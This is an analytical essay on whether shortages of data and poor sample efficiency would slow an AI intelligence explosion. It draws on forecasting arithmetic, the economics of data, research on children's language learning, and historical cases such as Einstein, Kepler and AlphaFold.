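The AI could describe its invention in a few papers and add them to its successor's training data, but a poor learner would not get much from them. The AI would have to write many varied examples, which takes computing power, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing. A company could avoid this extra work by keeping to familiar methods, but it would then give up some of its most promising ideas, which would also slow it down.

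Davidson thinks companies could make up for AI's greater need for data by improving either the AI-written examples or the learning algorithm. That greater need would disappear once AI learned as efficiently as a person. AI might then master new techniques faster than people do, because thousands of copies could together gain years of experience with a method invented last week, which no person could have.

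A reader of the Forethought newsletter suggested that an accelerating explosion might be unable to begin before that point. Researchers need good taste in experiments, and when the field changes quickly they must keep updating it from a few recent examples. A learner that needs thousands of examples would always be out of date. Davidson partly anticipates this in a note, expecting people to keep doing the work for which data are scarcest. Without people, he says, AI could get by with constant testing and very long periods of thought, which would slow progress greatly but not stop it.

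Davidson's answer explains how AI could match human researchers despite poor research taste, but it accounts less convincingly for acceleration. If people still choose the experiments, research can't go much faster than they can choose. If AI chooses them badly and makes up for it by running more, it uses more of a fixed supply of computing power for each success. The explosion may therefore depend on solving sample efficiency early, but Davidson expects AI to match people at it only late in the process.

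### Data better than any expert can provide

AI companies have improved the quality of their data mainly by discarding bad examples and collecting better ones from people. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models that its AI could learn from. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data companies can readily get from experts or their work.

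Above the ceiling, nobody has better examples to sell, so AI would have to make its own. It could think about a problem for a long time and train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. It could also practise on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, such as the factors of a large number. Human experts already build exercises whose answers they can check but couldn't find themselves. Davidson therefore expects data to keep improving beyond the ceiling, though the improvement would be slower and take more computing power.

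He adds that companies have been approaching the ceiling in many areas for some time. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he finds plausible, the effect is probably small. He would be surprised if the two effects together made the explosion last more than twice as long.

### A constant handicap and a growing one

Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each would slow later steps about as much as earlier ones. Suppose that without any shortage of data, the first step in AI's improvement would take 12 months, the second 8 and the third 5.3, each taking two-thirds as long as the one before. If a shortage makes every step take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months. Progress is slower, but each step is still a third shorter than the last.

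The result changes if the handicap grows by half with each step. The first step then takes 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would, the second 2.25 times, and the third about 3.4 times.

| Step | No handicap | Constant handicap | Growing handicap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 5.3 months | 18 months |

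If the handicap grows at this rate, AI keeps improving, but its progress never speeds up. If the handicap grew any faster, each step would take longer than the last.

More generally, suppose each step would normally take *q* times as long as the previous one, and the handicap multiplies by *g* at each step. Each step then takes *q* × *g* times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates only if *q* × *g* is less than 1. In Davidson's illustration, the handicap lengthens steps of four months and one month to six months and a month and a half. Here *q* is a quarter, so the handicap would have to quadruple at each step to cancel the acceleration.

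A small increase in the handicap could cancel the acceleration if the acceleration is weak. Forecasters often describe its strength with *r*, the returns to research on AI software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, and that an explosion requires *r* to be greater than 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In the simplest model, research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and a handicap that grew by only 12% per doubling would cancel the speedup.

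### Which handicap is more likely

Davidson expects the handicap to stay constant because a system already above the human level has no better human data to draw on for any further step. This is a good argument about systems far above the human level, but it doesn't quite fit the early steps, when experts could still check work slightly better than their own and old textbooks would still explain part of a new technique. This help would fade as AI moved further from what people know, so the handicap would grow.

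But a handicap that comes from losing human help can't keep growing once that help is worthless. If the handicap in the example rose from 10% to 30% to 50% and then stayed there, the four steps would take 13.2, 10.4, 8 and 5.3 months, so progress would still accelerate. Davidson also describes a model in which passing the ceiling makes acceleration stronger. If data become gradually harder to improve as they approach the ceiling, past progress already includes a small slowdown every year, and these slowdowns would end once AI passed the ceiling. He thinks this is less likely than a single slowdown at the ceiling.

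A larger worry is that forecasters may have misjudged where past progress came from. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If software efficiency had risen tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their designs don't look different enough to account for that. Better data may explain much of the gap. Beren Millidge, whom Reed cites on this point, writes in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that he sees few truly algorithmic improvements with a massive effect.

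Patel infers that data must be driving progress from how quickly weaker companies catch up. He notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and that a rival can extract training data from a model by asking it questions but can't extract the details of how the company trained it. This evidence is suggestive, but rivals also learn methods from published papers and from the employees they hire.

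If people supplied much of this better data, *r* may be lower than it appears. Suppose forecasters estimate *r* at 1.6, but only half of the measured progress came from research, and the other half came from buying ever better data from experts. If companies could no longer buy better data and found no replacement, *r* would be 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency would then take 19% longer than the last, instead of 23% less time. In the table's terms, this handicap grows by about half with each doubling. Davidson accepts the same reasoning for computing power. He says the estimate of *r* would halve if software progress ran half as fast without growth in the computing power used for training.

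His best reply would be that AI researchers could replace the experts. Making better data takes effort, and an explosion would supply a great deal of it. Epoch AI even raises the possibility that AI could drive an explosion just by building better training environments, since this might depend less on computing power than other advances do.

Spending on data doesn't show whether better learning reduces the need for data. In *A Stargate for Data*, the AI researcher Will Depue estimates that AI companies pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and he expects them to spend over $100 billion a year by 2030. That could mean that each improvement needs scarcer and more expensive data. But Depue also argues that data become more valuable as models improve, because learning the last 1% of a job may allow a company to automate all of it. Companies would then spend more on data even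 if it were no harder to produce.

Davidson's observation that progress hasn't visibly slowed doesn't help much either, because nobody can measure progress precisely enough. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency improves tenfold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. If a tenfold gain took 18 months instead of 12, the annual gain would fall to about 4.6-fold, which is well within that range. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* therefore proposes isolating the role of data. For example, researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on the same old data, then repeat the comparison with new data.

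For now, the handicap seems more likely to stay constant in work such as mathematics and much of programming, where AI can create hard exercises and check the answers itself. It seems more likely to grow where each advance requires longer projects and feedback that can come only from people or real events. AI research includes both kinds of work, so Davidson's assumption that the handicap stays constant is still unproven, though his arithmetic is right.

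### Learning the world's jobs

An intelligence explosion confined to AI research would produce a system that had never done most jobs. People disagree about how much new data it would need. In May 2026 David Rein, a researcher who designs tests for AI models, took the position that existing datasets are enough for superintelligence, and Bradley disagreed. The answer depends partly on what "superintelligence" means. Existing data might be enough to develop a mind that learns any job faster than a person. But even the best learner couldn't work out from that data how a particular factory runs if nobody has written it down.

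Davidson's argument doesn't depend on Rein's claim, because he expects companies to gather new data after the explosion. If the whole world cooperated, he says, 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras. After four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience of every job. Skills specific to one position would take longer, because the AI would have to shadow the person who held it.

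The plan would take 867,000 people, or 1,000 for each of the 867 detailed occupations on the US government's standard list. If each person recorded 700 hours of work at the $150 an hour that OpenAI reportedly paid the bankers, the total cost would be about $91 billion. That is less than Depue expects companies to spend on data in a single year by 2030.

But because the 300 years of recordings would be made in four months, none would show how a decision turned out two years later. Recordings of 1,000 people at different stages of their projects could cover every stage of a long project, but an AI would have to rely on company records to connect early choices with late results. The plan therefore suits accountancy better than slower work such as drug development.

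The plan also assumes a learner at least as efficient as a person, since current training methods can't make much use of such recordings. Davidson accepts that today's algorithms would need millions of examples of each job, and his four months begin only after the explosion has produced better algorithms.

Davidson is more worried that firms will refuse to share their data. A firm's private knowledge is often its main advantage over competitors, and those competitors could soon be using an AI that had learned it. AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way," and he expects this practice to change when the data become valuable enough, because an AI company could then offer a firm more than all its expected future profits.

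His own paper explains how the market could fail to do so. In an example from Forethought, three firms that make bread, butter and cheese each earn $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the firm that held out takes $4 because the others need it. The two sellers share at most $1, less than the $2 they earned before, so no pair of firms wants to sell. If all three intend to sell, at least one can expect no more than $3, so it would do better to hold out for $4.

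The AI company might get round this by making an offer that lapses unless all three firms accept. A firm that held out would then keep only its original $1, so all three should accept anything better. But competition authorities might object to a deal covering an entire industry, and some chief executives would refuse any price because they want to keep running their companies.

Davidson finds it more convincing that an AI would learn from a firm's data and work only for that firm. A reader of Depue's essay suggested much the same thing, after predicting that large companies will insist that AI suppliers keep none of their data. The reader said that many publishers who sold their archives to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 now regret it.

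Learning within one firm would be slower than learning from a whole industry. In four months, ten accountants would provide a little over three years of recorded experience, instead of more than 300. That would still be plenty for a system that learned as efficiently as a person, but far too little for one that needed millions of examples. Exclusive deals would also prevent the AI company from using what the system learned at one firm to improve the model it sells to everyone else, so automation could spread through the economy without contributing much to AI self-improvement.

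Davidson acknowledges further obstacles. Firms may not trust an AI company to keep its promises, employees may resist training their replacements, and human managers are often slow to adopt new technology. Laws on customer data could also cause delays, especially in heavily regulated industries. He doubts these laws would be a strong barrier, because firms already let cloud providers handle sensitive data, and an AI could learn on a firm's own computers.

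He expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, because a firm that refused to automate would struggle against one that had. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. This guess doesn't cover courts, public hospitals and government departments, which can't lose customers to a rival that adopts AI sooner.

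## What human learning shows

Davidson cites the human brain as proof that a learner can pick up almost any job from little data. Reed answers that even clever people have to practise.

### Words and miles

Estimates of how much speech children hear vary. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 a day, which would make 44 million over the same period. By college age, the average person has encountered about 350 million words, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026).

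The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), estimates that the largest language models are trained on about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 7.5 trillion words. That is about 20,000 times as many words as the college student has encountered and 400,000 times as many as the four-year-old has heard at 13,000 words a day. Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* claims that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Someone who heard 13,000 words a day would hear about 440 billion words in that time, so the figure seems to describe an older model with a smaller training set.

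These ratios exaggerate the child's advantage, because the models also learn law, medicine and dozens of languages. A child learns more from each word than a model does, since the speaker is usually looking at or doing something relevant.

Driving shows a similar gap. The British driving test agency says that learners take 45 hours of lessons on average and practise for another 22. At 25 miles an hour, this is about 1,700 miles. By 2020, when it opened its driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix, Waymo had reported more than 20 million miles on public roads and some 15 billion in simulation. The road miles alone are about 12,000 times the learner's. But Waymo drove many of those road miles to find out whether the car was safe. Examiners can let a teenager onto the road after a test of about 40 minutes because they already know a great deal about how people drive.

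### Models with a child's share of words

A fairer comparison gives the model as little data as a child gets. Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, about what a child hears by the age of 13. A smaller track allows only ten million. The main grammar test uses pairs of English sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people who took the test agreed with the answer key about 89% of the time.

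*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score in the 2026 multilingual track was 80.75% on 6 May, while the competition was still running. In October, Edman and Fraser (2026) described a model in *Qwenfant* that ranked first in that track when they submitted it. It scored 11 points above their baseline across English, Dutch and Chinese, and much of the gain came from using a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. The result shows that a model can learn a lot from a small amount of well-chosen text. But the large model had presumably been trained on far more than 100 million words, so the result doesn't show what a learner could do with only as much language as a child gets.

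Most entrants have also given their models more than a child gets. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that a model trained on 100 million words ten times processes a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Speech to children made up only about a tenth of the 2024 winner's training text, and the 2025 winner of the ten-million-word track used none. Bazin and colleagues find that even with these advantages, the models generally do worse than people on grammar.

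A larger difference is in learning from a few examples. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the organisers of the 2025 competition considered testing models with instructions in the prompt instead of extra training, but gave up the idea because 100 million words are too few for models to learn reliably from their context. The paper cites research in which the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children can learn from a few examples after a small fraction of that much language. A preschooler who hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo can say it the next day.

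That example comes from Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, who offers a possible explanation for the gap. Frank used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

t^κ,

where *t* is the child's age. If an hour of speech always taught the child equally much, κ would be 1, and the odds would double between 15 months and 30. Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, the odds grow about 1,500-fold over those 15 months. He also trained models of the GPT-2 type on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about a three-year-old's total, and found that their κ stayed near 1.

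Some of the children's acceleration may come from maturing brains or better control of the mouth, since the parents reported what their children said, not what they understood. But Frank also suggests that children learn to learn, by using the words and grammar they know to work out what new words mean. To that extent, the information a child has gathered makes the child more intelligent in the sense used in this debate, because the child can learn more from the next sentence.

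The competition gives some idea of how hard it is to make models learn this way. Charpentier and colleagues report that new network designs and training objectives helped most, while the most popular approach, putting the data in a better order, helped less. They mention entrants beating the baselines only in the ten-million-word track and in a new track where models could learn from a teacher model. In the main track, the baselines included the previous year's winner. These results come from small academic teams, so they are weak evidence of what a large company or thousands of automated researchers could do, but they give no sign that a solution is near.

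### What a child sees

LeCun objects that counting words leaves out most of a child's data. In the version that Le quotes, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends signals to the brain through a million nerve fibres at ten bytes a second per fibre. The total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes,

which LeCun puts at 50 times the data behind the biggest language models. A lower version appears in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. There the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text on the internet.

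The lower figure fits the physiology better. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006) used recordings from guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human eye sends about ten million bits a second. Two eyes would then send about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes in 16,000 hours. By this count, a child has as much raw data as a language model, so isn't especially efficient with data.

Raw bytes are a poor measure of how much a child can learn from what it sees. Most of what the eye sends to the brain is predictable from what it sent a moment earlier, so it conveys little information in Shannon's sense. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but argues that a system needs this redundancy to learn structure without a teacher. He may be right about learning how objects move. Blind children are a good test for language, because they receive no visual data. Landau and Gleitman (1985) found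 in *Language and Experience* that blind children learn to talk much as other children do, and even use words such as "look" and "see" sensibly. These children still have touch, hearing and people who talk to them about what they are holding, so the finding rules out sight as the explanation for language learning, but not the other senses.

Attempts to train models on images as well as language, which is closer to how children learn, have had mixed results. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. This might mean that images add little, or that nobody yet knows how to train small models on them. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* describes a model trained on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of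 the time, compared with 25% by chance. Evan Kidd, who studies language development, called such results "existence proofs" that children could learn words this way.

Transcripts alone seem not to teach meaning fully. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of the speech in individual children's home videos. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. This would be expected if children learn grammar largely from speech and learn much of what words refer to by looking and touching.

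Sight must matter more for driving, since learners have already watched the road for years from the passenger seat. But that experience is useful for many other things, and they didn't have to collect it again for the driving test. An AI with a good general model of the physical world could likewise reuse what it already knows.

### What evolution could have passed on

Children may also inherit some of the information they need to learn a language. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky argued that the speech a child hears is compatible with infinitely many grammars, so children must be born with constraints on which ones they consider. If evolution supplied those constraints, a fair count of the child's data would include the information that natural selection accumulated in the child's ancestors over millions of years.

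The size of the genome limits how much information people can inherit through it. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each holds at most two bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. That has to specify the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body as well as the brain. Natural selection seems to preserve only about a tenth of the genome, which would leave tens of megabytes. Mahoney's estimate for the brain is lower still, at ten million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

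The human genome is too small to hold the text used to train a language model. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per letter, so 7.5 trillion words of five letters each contain nearly 4 × 10¹³ bits, about 6,000 times the capacity of the whole genome. Genes therefore can't have given children a substitute for the trillions of words in a model's training text. They also can't contain much detail about driving, chess or chemistry, because none of these existed for most of human evolution.

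A learning algorithm, though, could easily fit in the genome. A few megabytes are plenty for rules about how brain cells connect and change, and for a tendency to watch faces and listen to voices. In Benthall's terms, this would be a very good prior. The genome's limited size therefore weakens the claim that evolution did the child's learning in advance, but evolution may still have found an excellent way to learn.

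A short answer can take a lot of work to find, as factoring showed. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) repeats an estimate that natural selection went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans. He adds that the true difficulty of evolving intelligence could be almost arbitrarily higher, because planets where it never evolved have no one to observe the failures.

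Yudkowsky nevertheless expects the problem to be easier for engineers than it was for evolution. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*, and has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading at all. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage would need about 875 generations to spread and would have a 94% chance of dying out first. Evolution also can't plan. Freely rotating wheels are very efficient but rare in living things, because half a wheel is useless. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building any of it.

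It is reasonable to treat evolution's effort as an upper bound on the difficulty of designing a learner as efficient as a person, but the bound is so high that it is little help in predicting when AI will reach that point. The human brain shows that such a learner can run on about 20 watts and that its initial design can fit into less than a gigabyte. Automated researchers might take a year or a century to find an equally good design, and in either case their search would be far more efficient than evolution's, which took 10³⁰ organisms.

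### The argument from culture

People learn most of what they know from other people, which is the basis for an argument that information matters more than intelligence. Human brains have changed little in about 50,000 years, but in that time people have gone from stone tools to particle colliders. On this argument, the difference must come from what people have accumulated and passed on.

Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes how the explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861, although the Yandruwandha people lived there without difficulty. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but didn't prepare it in the way that removes its poison. The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a recipe that generations of trial and error had produced.

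The premise about brains is safer over a shorter period. At 25 years per generation, 50,000 years is 2,000 generations, more than twice as long as Yudkowsky's mutation needs to spread. He also cites a claim that human genetic change sped up as much as a hundredfold after farming began, though he suspects much of the change involved traits like digesting milk. The argument from culture is strongest for the last 500 years, which include nearly all of modern science but only about 20 generations, too few for a modest genetic advantage to spread widely.

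But the amount of thinking grew even over those 500 years. The world's population rose from about half a billion to more than eight billion, and a far larger share of people learned to read and worked on scientific problems. Much of what they passed on also came from thought. Calculus and long multiplication, for example, are methods that people worked out by reasoning, not records of observations. They save later generations work, just as a weaker machine is saved work when a powerful one writes down a number's factors for it. Culture therefore shows that one person can't get far alone in a lifetime, but not how much of our accumulated knowledge had to come from observing the world.

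### Why chimpanzees did not build colliders

Yudkowsky counters that chimpanzees never accumulated such a stock. He thinks that even if they had technology that copied skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Communication and individual intelligence are both necessary, so it makes little sense to give communication all the credit.

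People have tried something like his thought experiment. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home as if she were a child. After years of coaching, she could say about four words. Because apes have poor control of their voices, a later team led by Herbert Terrace taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned about 125 signs, but Terrace concluded that he never combined them into sentences. Both animals had much of the information a human child gets, but they could not make much use of it.

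The biological changes behind human intelligence seem to have been modest. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky notes that they look like enlarged versions with many small adjustments but no organs that are mostly new. He thinks better algorithms contributed more than size, since evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced human intelligence much sooner if size were enough.

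Yudkowsky also draws an inference from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If evolution found a way to do the same thinking with 19%, and more thinking brought no benefit, brains should have shrunk. They grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms made larger brains worth the extra energy. He sees no sign in this history that each gain in intelligence took ten times as long as the last. However, the fossil record gives brain sizes and dates, neither of which directly measures intelligence.

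The changes may have mainly improved the ability to learn from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to apes and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on tests about space, quantity and causes. On social tests, such as copying a demonstrated solution, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. A small improvement in this ability could have had huge effects, because it let each generation start from what the previous one knew.

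This raises a problem for Yudkowsky, which he discusses at length. If humans gained their great advantage by crossing a threshold into cumulative culture, a species might be able to make that gain only once. AI systems already start with most of what humanity has written, so they have crossed the threshold too, and a somewhat better mind might gain nothing comparable to the leap from chimpanzees to humans.

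Yudkowsky replies that people may be only barely over the threshold. They pass on skills slowly, through years of speech and demonstration, while AI systems could copy a skill whole. He also points to the printing press, which improved communication among people who could already talk and write, yet seems to have brought returns well beyond those of writing itself. He is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past". That is a fair reason for doubt, but he admits that raw growth records can't easily confirm or refute claims about one-time gains.

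The cases of Viki the chimpanzee and the explorers Burke and Wills suggest that intelligence and information are complements. Viki lacked the ability to use the information she was given, while Burke and Wills were able enough but didn't have the information they needed. We can't infer from either case whether an AI company is now shorter of intelligence or information.

### Practice and ability

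Even within a rich culture, each person has to learn skills individually, and psychologists have measured how much practice contributes. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, combined 88 studies. Differences in practice accounted for about a quarter of the variance in performance at games such as chess, and about a fifth in music and sport. The share was about 4% in education and 1% in professions. (Variance measures how much people differ, and the share explained is the square of the correlation, so a quarter corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.)

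These figures depend on what counts as practice. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who developed the idea of deliberate practice, objected that many of the studies included activities without a teacher or a specific goal. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019), Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met his definition and found that practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. Such corrections involve a lot of judgement, and people's memories of how much they practised years ago are unreliable.

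Ability explains only part of the variance in skill that practice leaves unexplained. In *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (2016), Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between fluid reasoning and chess skill, which is about 6% of the variance. The link was stronger among children and weaker among ranked players. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.31 between cognitive ability tests and job performance, or about 10% of the variance, compared with earlier estimates of around 0.5. Starting age, teaching, personality, luck and measurement error could account for much of the rest.

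Reed's side can't use these results to show that practice matters more than intelligence, because neither explains most of the difference between people. The other side can't conclude from the 1% figure for professions that a clever system could do without practice, because the percentages describe differences among people who have nearly all practised. If every surgeon in a study had trained for 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in their performance, even though they all needed training to operate competently.

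Gobet and Campitelli (2007) asked Argentine chess players how long they had practised before they became masters. The fastest had needed about 3,000 hours and the slowest more than 23,000, nearly eight times as many. Some people need much less practice than others, for whatever combination of reasons, but every master in the study had needed thousands of hours.

People may differ less in simpler learning. *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) analysed records from educational software and found that students started with very different levels of knowledge but improved at similar rates. After an initial lesson, a typical student needed about seven attempts at each component of a skill to reach 80% accuracy. That is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands Patel describes for current AI models, although the students had also had years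 of schooling.

An AI could need less practice than humans do, since natural selection did not optimise people to learn chess in as few hours as possible. But even a system that needed only seven operations to learn a surgical procedure would have to perform them and wait to see how the patients recovered.

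## What the history of science shows

An AI that had gone beyond its teachers would have to find out what nobody knows yet, as scientists do. The history of science is therefore a closer guide to what would limit it than human learning, which is mostly picking up what somebody else already knows. Some discoveries required only drawing a conclusion from evidence already in print, while others were impossible until someone had made new measurements.

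### General relativity

Einstein's theory of gravity is the usual example of a discovery that came from thinking, but it required more information than three webcam frames of a falling apple could provide. Einstein had Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and Michelson and Morley's experiment, which found no change in the speed of light as the Earth moved. He also knew that an object's inertial mass, which resists a push, equals its gravitational mass, which gravity acts on. *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026) notes that Newton had confirmed this to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later to one part in a billion.

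That equality carries a lot of information. If a physicist had thought the ratio of the two masses could be anything from zero to two, finding it within a billionth of one would provide about 30 bits. Newton's theory doesn't explain the equality, and physicists accepted it as a coincidence for two centuries. In 1907, without any new measurement to prompt him, Einstein realised that a person falling off a roof would feel no gravity, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing.

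The rest took eight years, partly because of mistakes. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations failed to match Newton's law where gravity is weak. They published a worse theory instead. A better reasoner with the same evidence could have saved about two years.

Observation helped Einstein to see that the 1913 theory was wrong. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves forward by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and the pull of the other planets accounts for all but 43 of them. The 1913 theory gave only 18. The final theory gives an extra shift, in radians per orbit, of

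6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* is Mercury's average distance from the Sun and *e* measures how elongated the orbit is. This comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, and over the 415 orbits in a century it adds up to 43 arcseconds. Astronomers already knew every quantity in the formula, so Einstein could not have adjusted any of them to fit.

Later observations ruled out alternatives. Gunnar Nordström had published a rival theory in 1913 that was also consistent with the equality of the two masses but predicted that gravity doesn't bend light. Einstein had predicted in 1911 that starlight passing the Sun would bend by about 0.87 arcseconds, half the figure his final theory gave. An expedition set out to measure the bending in 1914, but the First World War stopped it. If it had succeeded, it would have refuted his 1911 prediction. In 1919 British astronomers got results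 of about 1.6 and 2.0 arcseconds, close to the final theory's 1.75.

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that general relativity could not have come from finding patterns in data, because Newton's theory already fitted nearly all the data. A system designed only to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce, and might have explained Mercury's orbit with an undiscovered planet. He thinks a current language model could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but could not invent those assumptions. Zahavy says Einstein invented them by imagining how it would feel to fall, and therefore suggests that AI needs simulated worlds to experiment in.

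Few observations contradicted Newton's theory, but Einstein could also use those that agreed with it. These included the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which turned out to be the most important clue. An AI system might not need to imagine falling, as Einstein did, to notice that the two masses agree to one part in a billion. The history of general relativity therefore supports the view that scientists can overlook the meaning of evidence they already have, though Einstein needed the measured precession of Mercury's orbit to choose between his own theories.

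### Papers that nobody had read together

The evidence for a discovery can also be scattered. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of medical papers whose authors took almost no notice of each other. One group reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump too easily. The other reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Swanson, who had no medical training, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

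In 1989 DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah published a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients. The oil helped those who had Raynaud's syndrome on its own, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease. A good hypothesis had come from reading alone, but doctors needed the trial to learn which patients would benefit.

AI should be well suited to finding connections across medical papers, because no person can read them all. The difficulty is choosing which connections to test. Ten thousand medical topics form about 50 million pairs, and most of those pairs have no useful connection. Swanson's success shows that published papers contain some unnoticed discoveries, but nobody knows how many.

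A system can also get credit for a discovery when it has only found a published answer. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that its model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the keeper of a list of open problems had missed. That was useful, but Swanson went further by drawing a conclusion that appeared in neither group of papers.

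### Kepler and Tycho Brahe

Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses depended on new measurements. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had spent decades recording the positions of stars and planets with the naked eye. His measurements were accurate to within about one or two arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), while those of earlier astronomers could be off by ten.

Kepler began working on Tycho's observations of Mars in 1600. His best theory with a circular orbit missed some of them by eight arcminutes. He trusted Tycho too much to ignore the difference, and he later wrote that these eight minutes had shown the way to a reform of all astronomy. Mars's orbit is only about 0.4% narrower than it is long, and the ten-arcminute errors in older observations would have hidden the discrepancy, leaving him no reason to give up the circle.

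So no astronomer, however brilliant, could have established the ellipse from the older data. Better data was not enough either. Tycho had his own measurements for years and concluded that the Sun goes round the Earth, and Kepler needed about five years of calculation to find the ellipse in them. A modern computer could fit it to the same figures in less than a second, so a much faster thinker would have avoided Kepler's years of calculation but would still have needed Tycho's decades of observation.

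### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it can do. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take years. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered a contest to predict shapes that experimenters had found but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments.

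DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that started with seven in 1971. Producing them again would cost about $17 billion, based on a common estimate of roughly $100,000 each. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related proteins in other species. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so these comparisons help predict the protein's shape. AlphaFold is much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

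This is strong evidence that information matters, but every other team in the contest could use the same archive. Between the contests of 2018 and 2020, the archive grew by less than a fifth, while the winning score on the hardest proteins rose from under 60 to 87. Most of that improvement must have come from a better way of learning.

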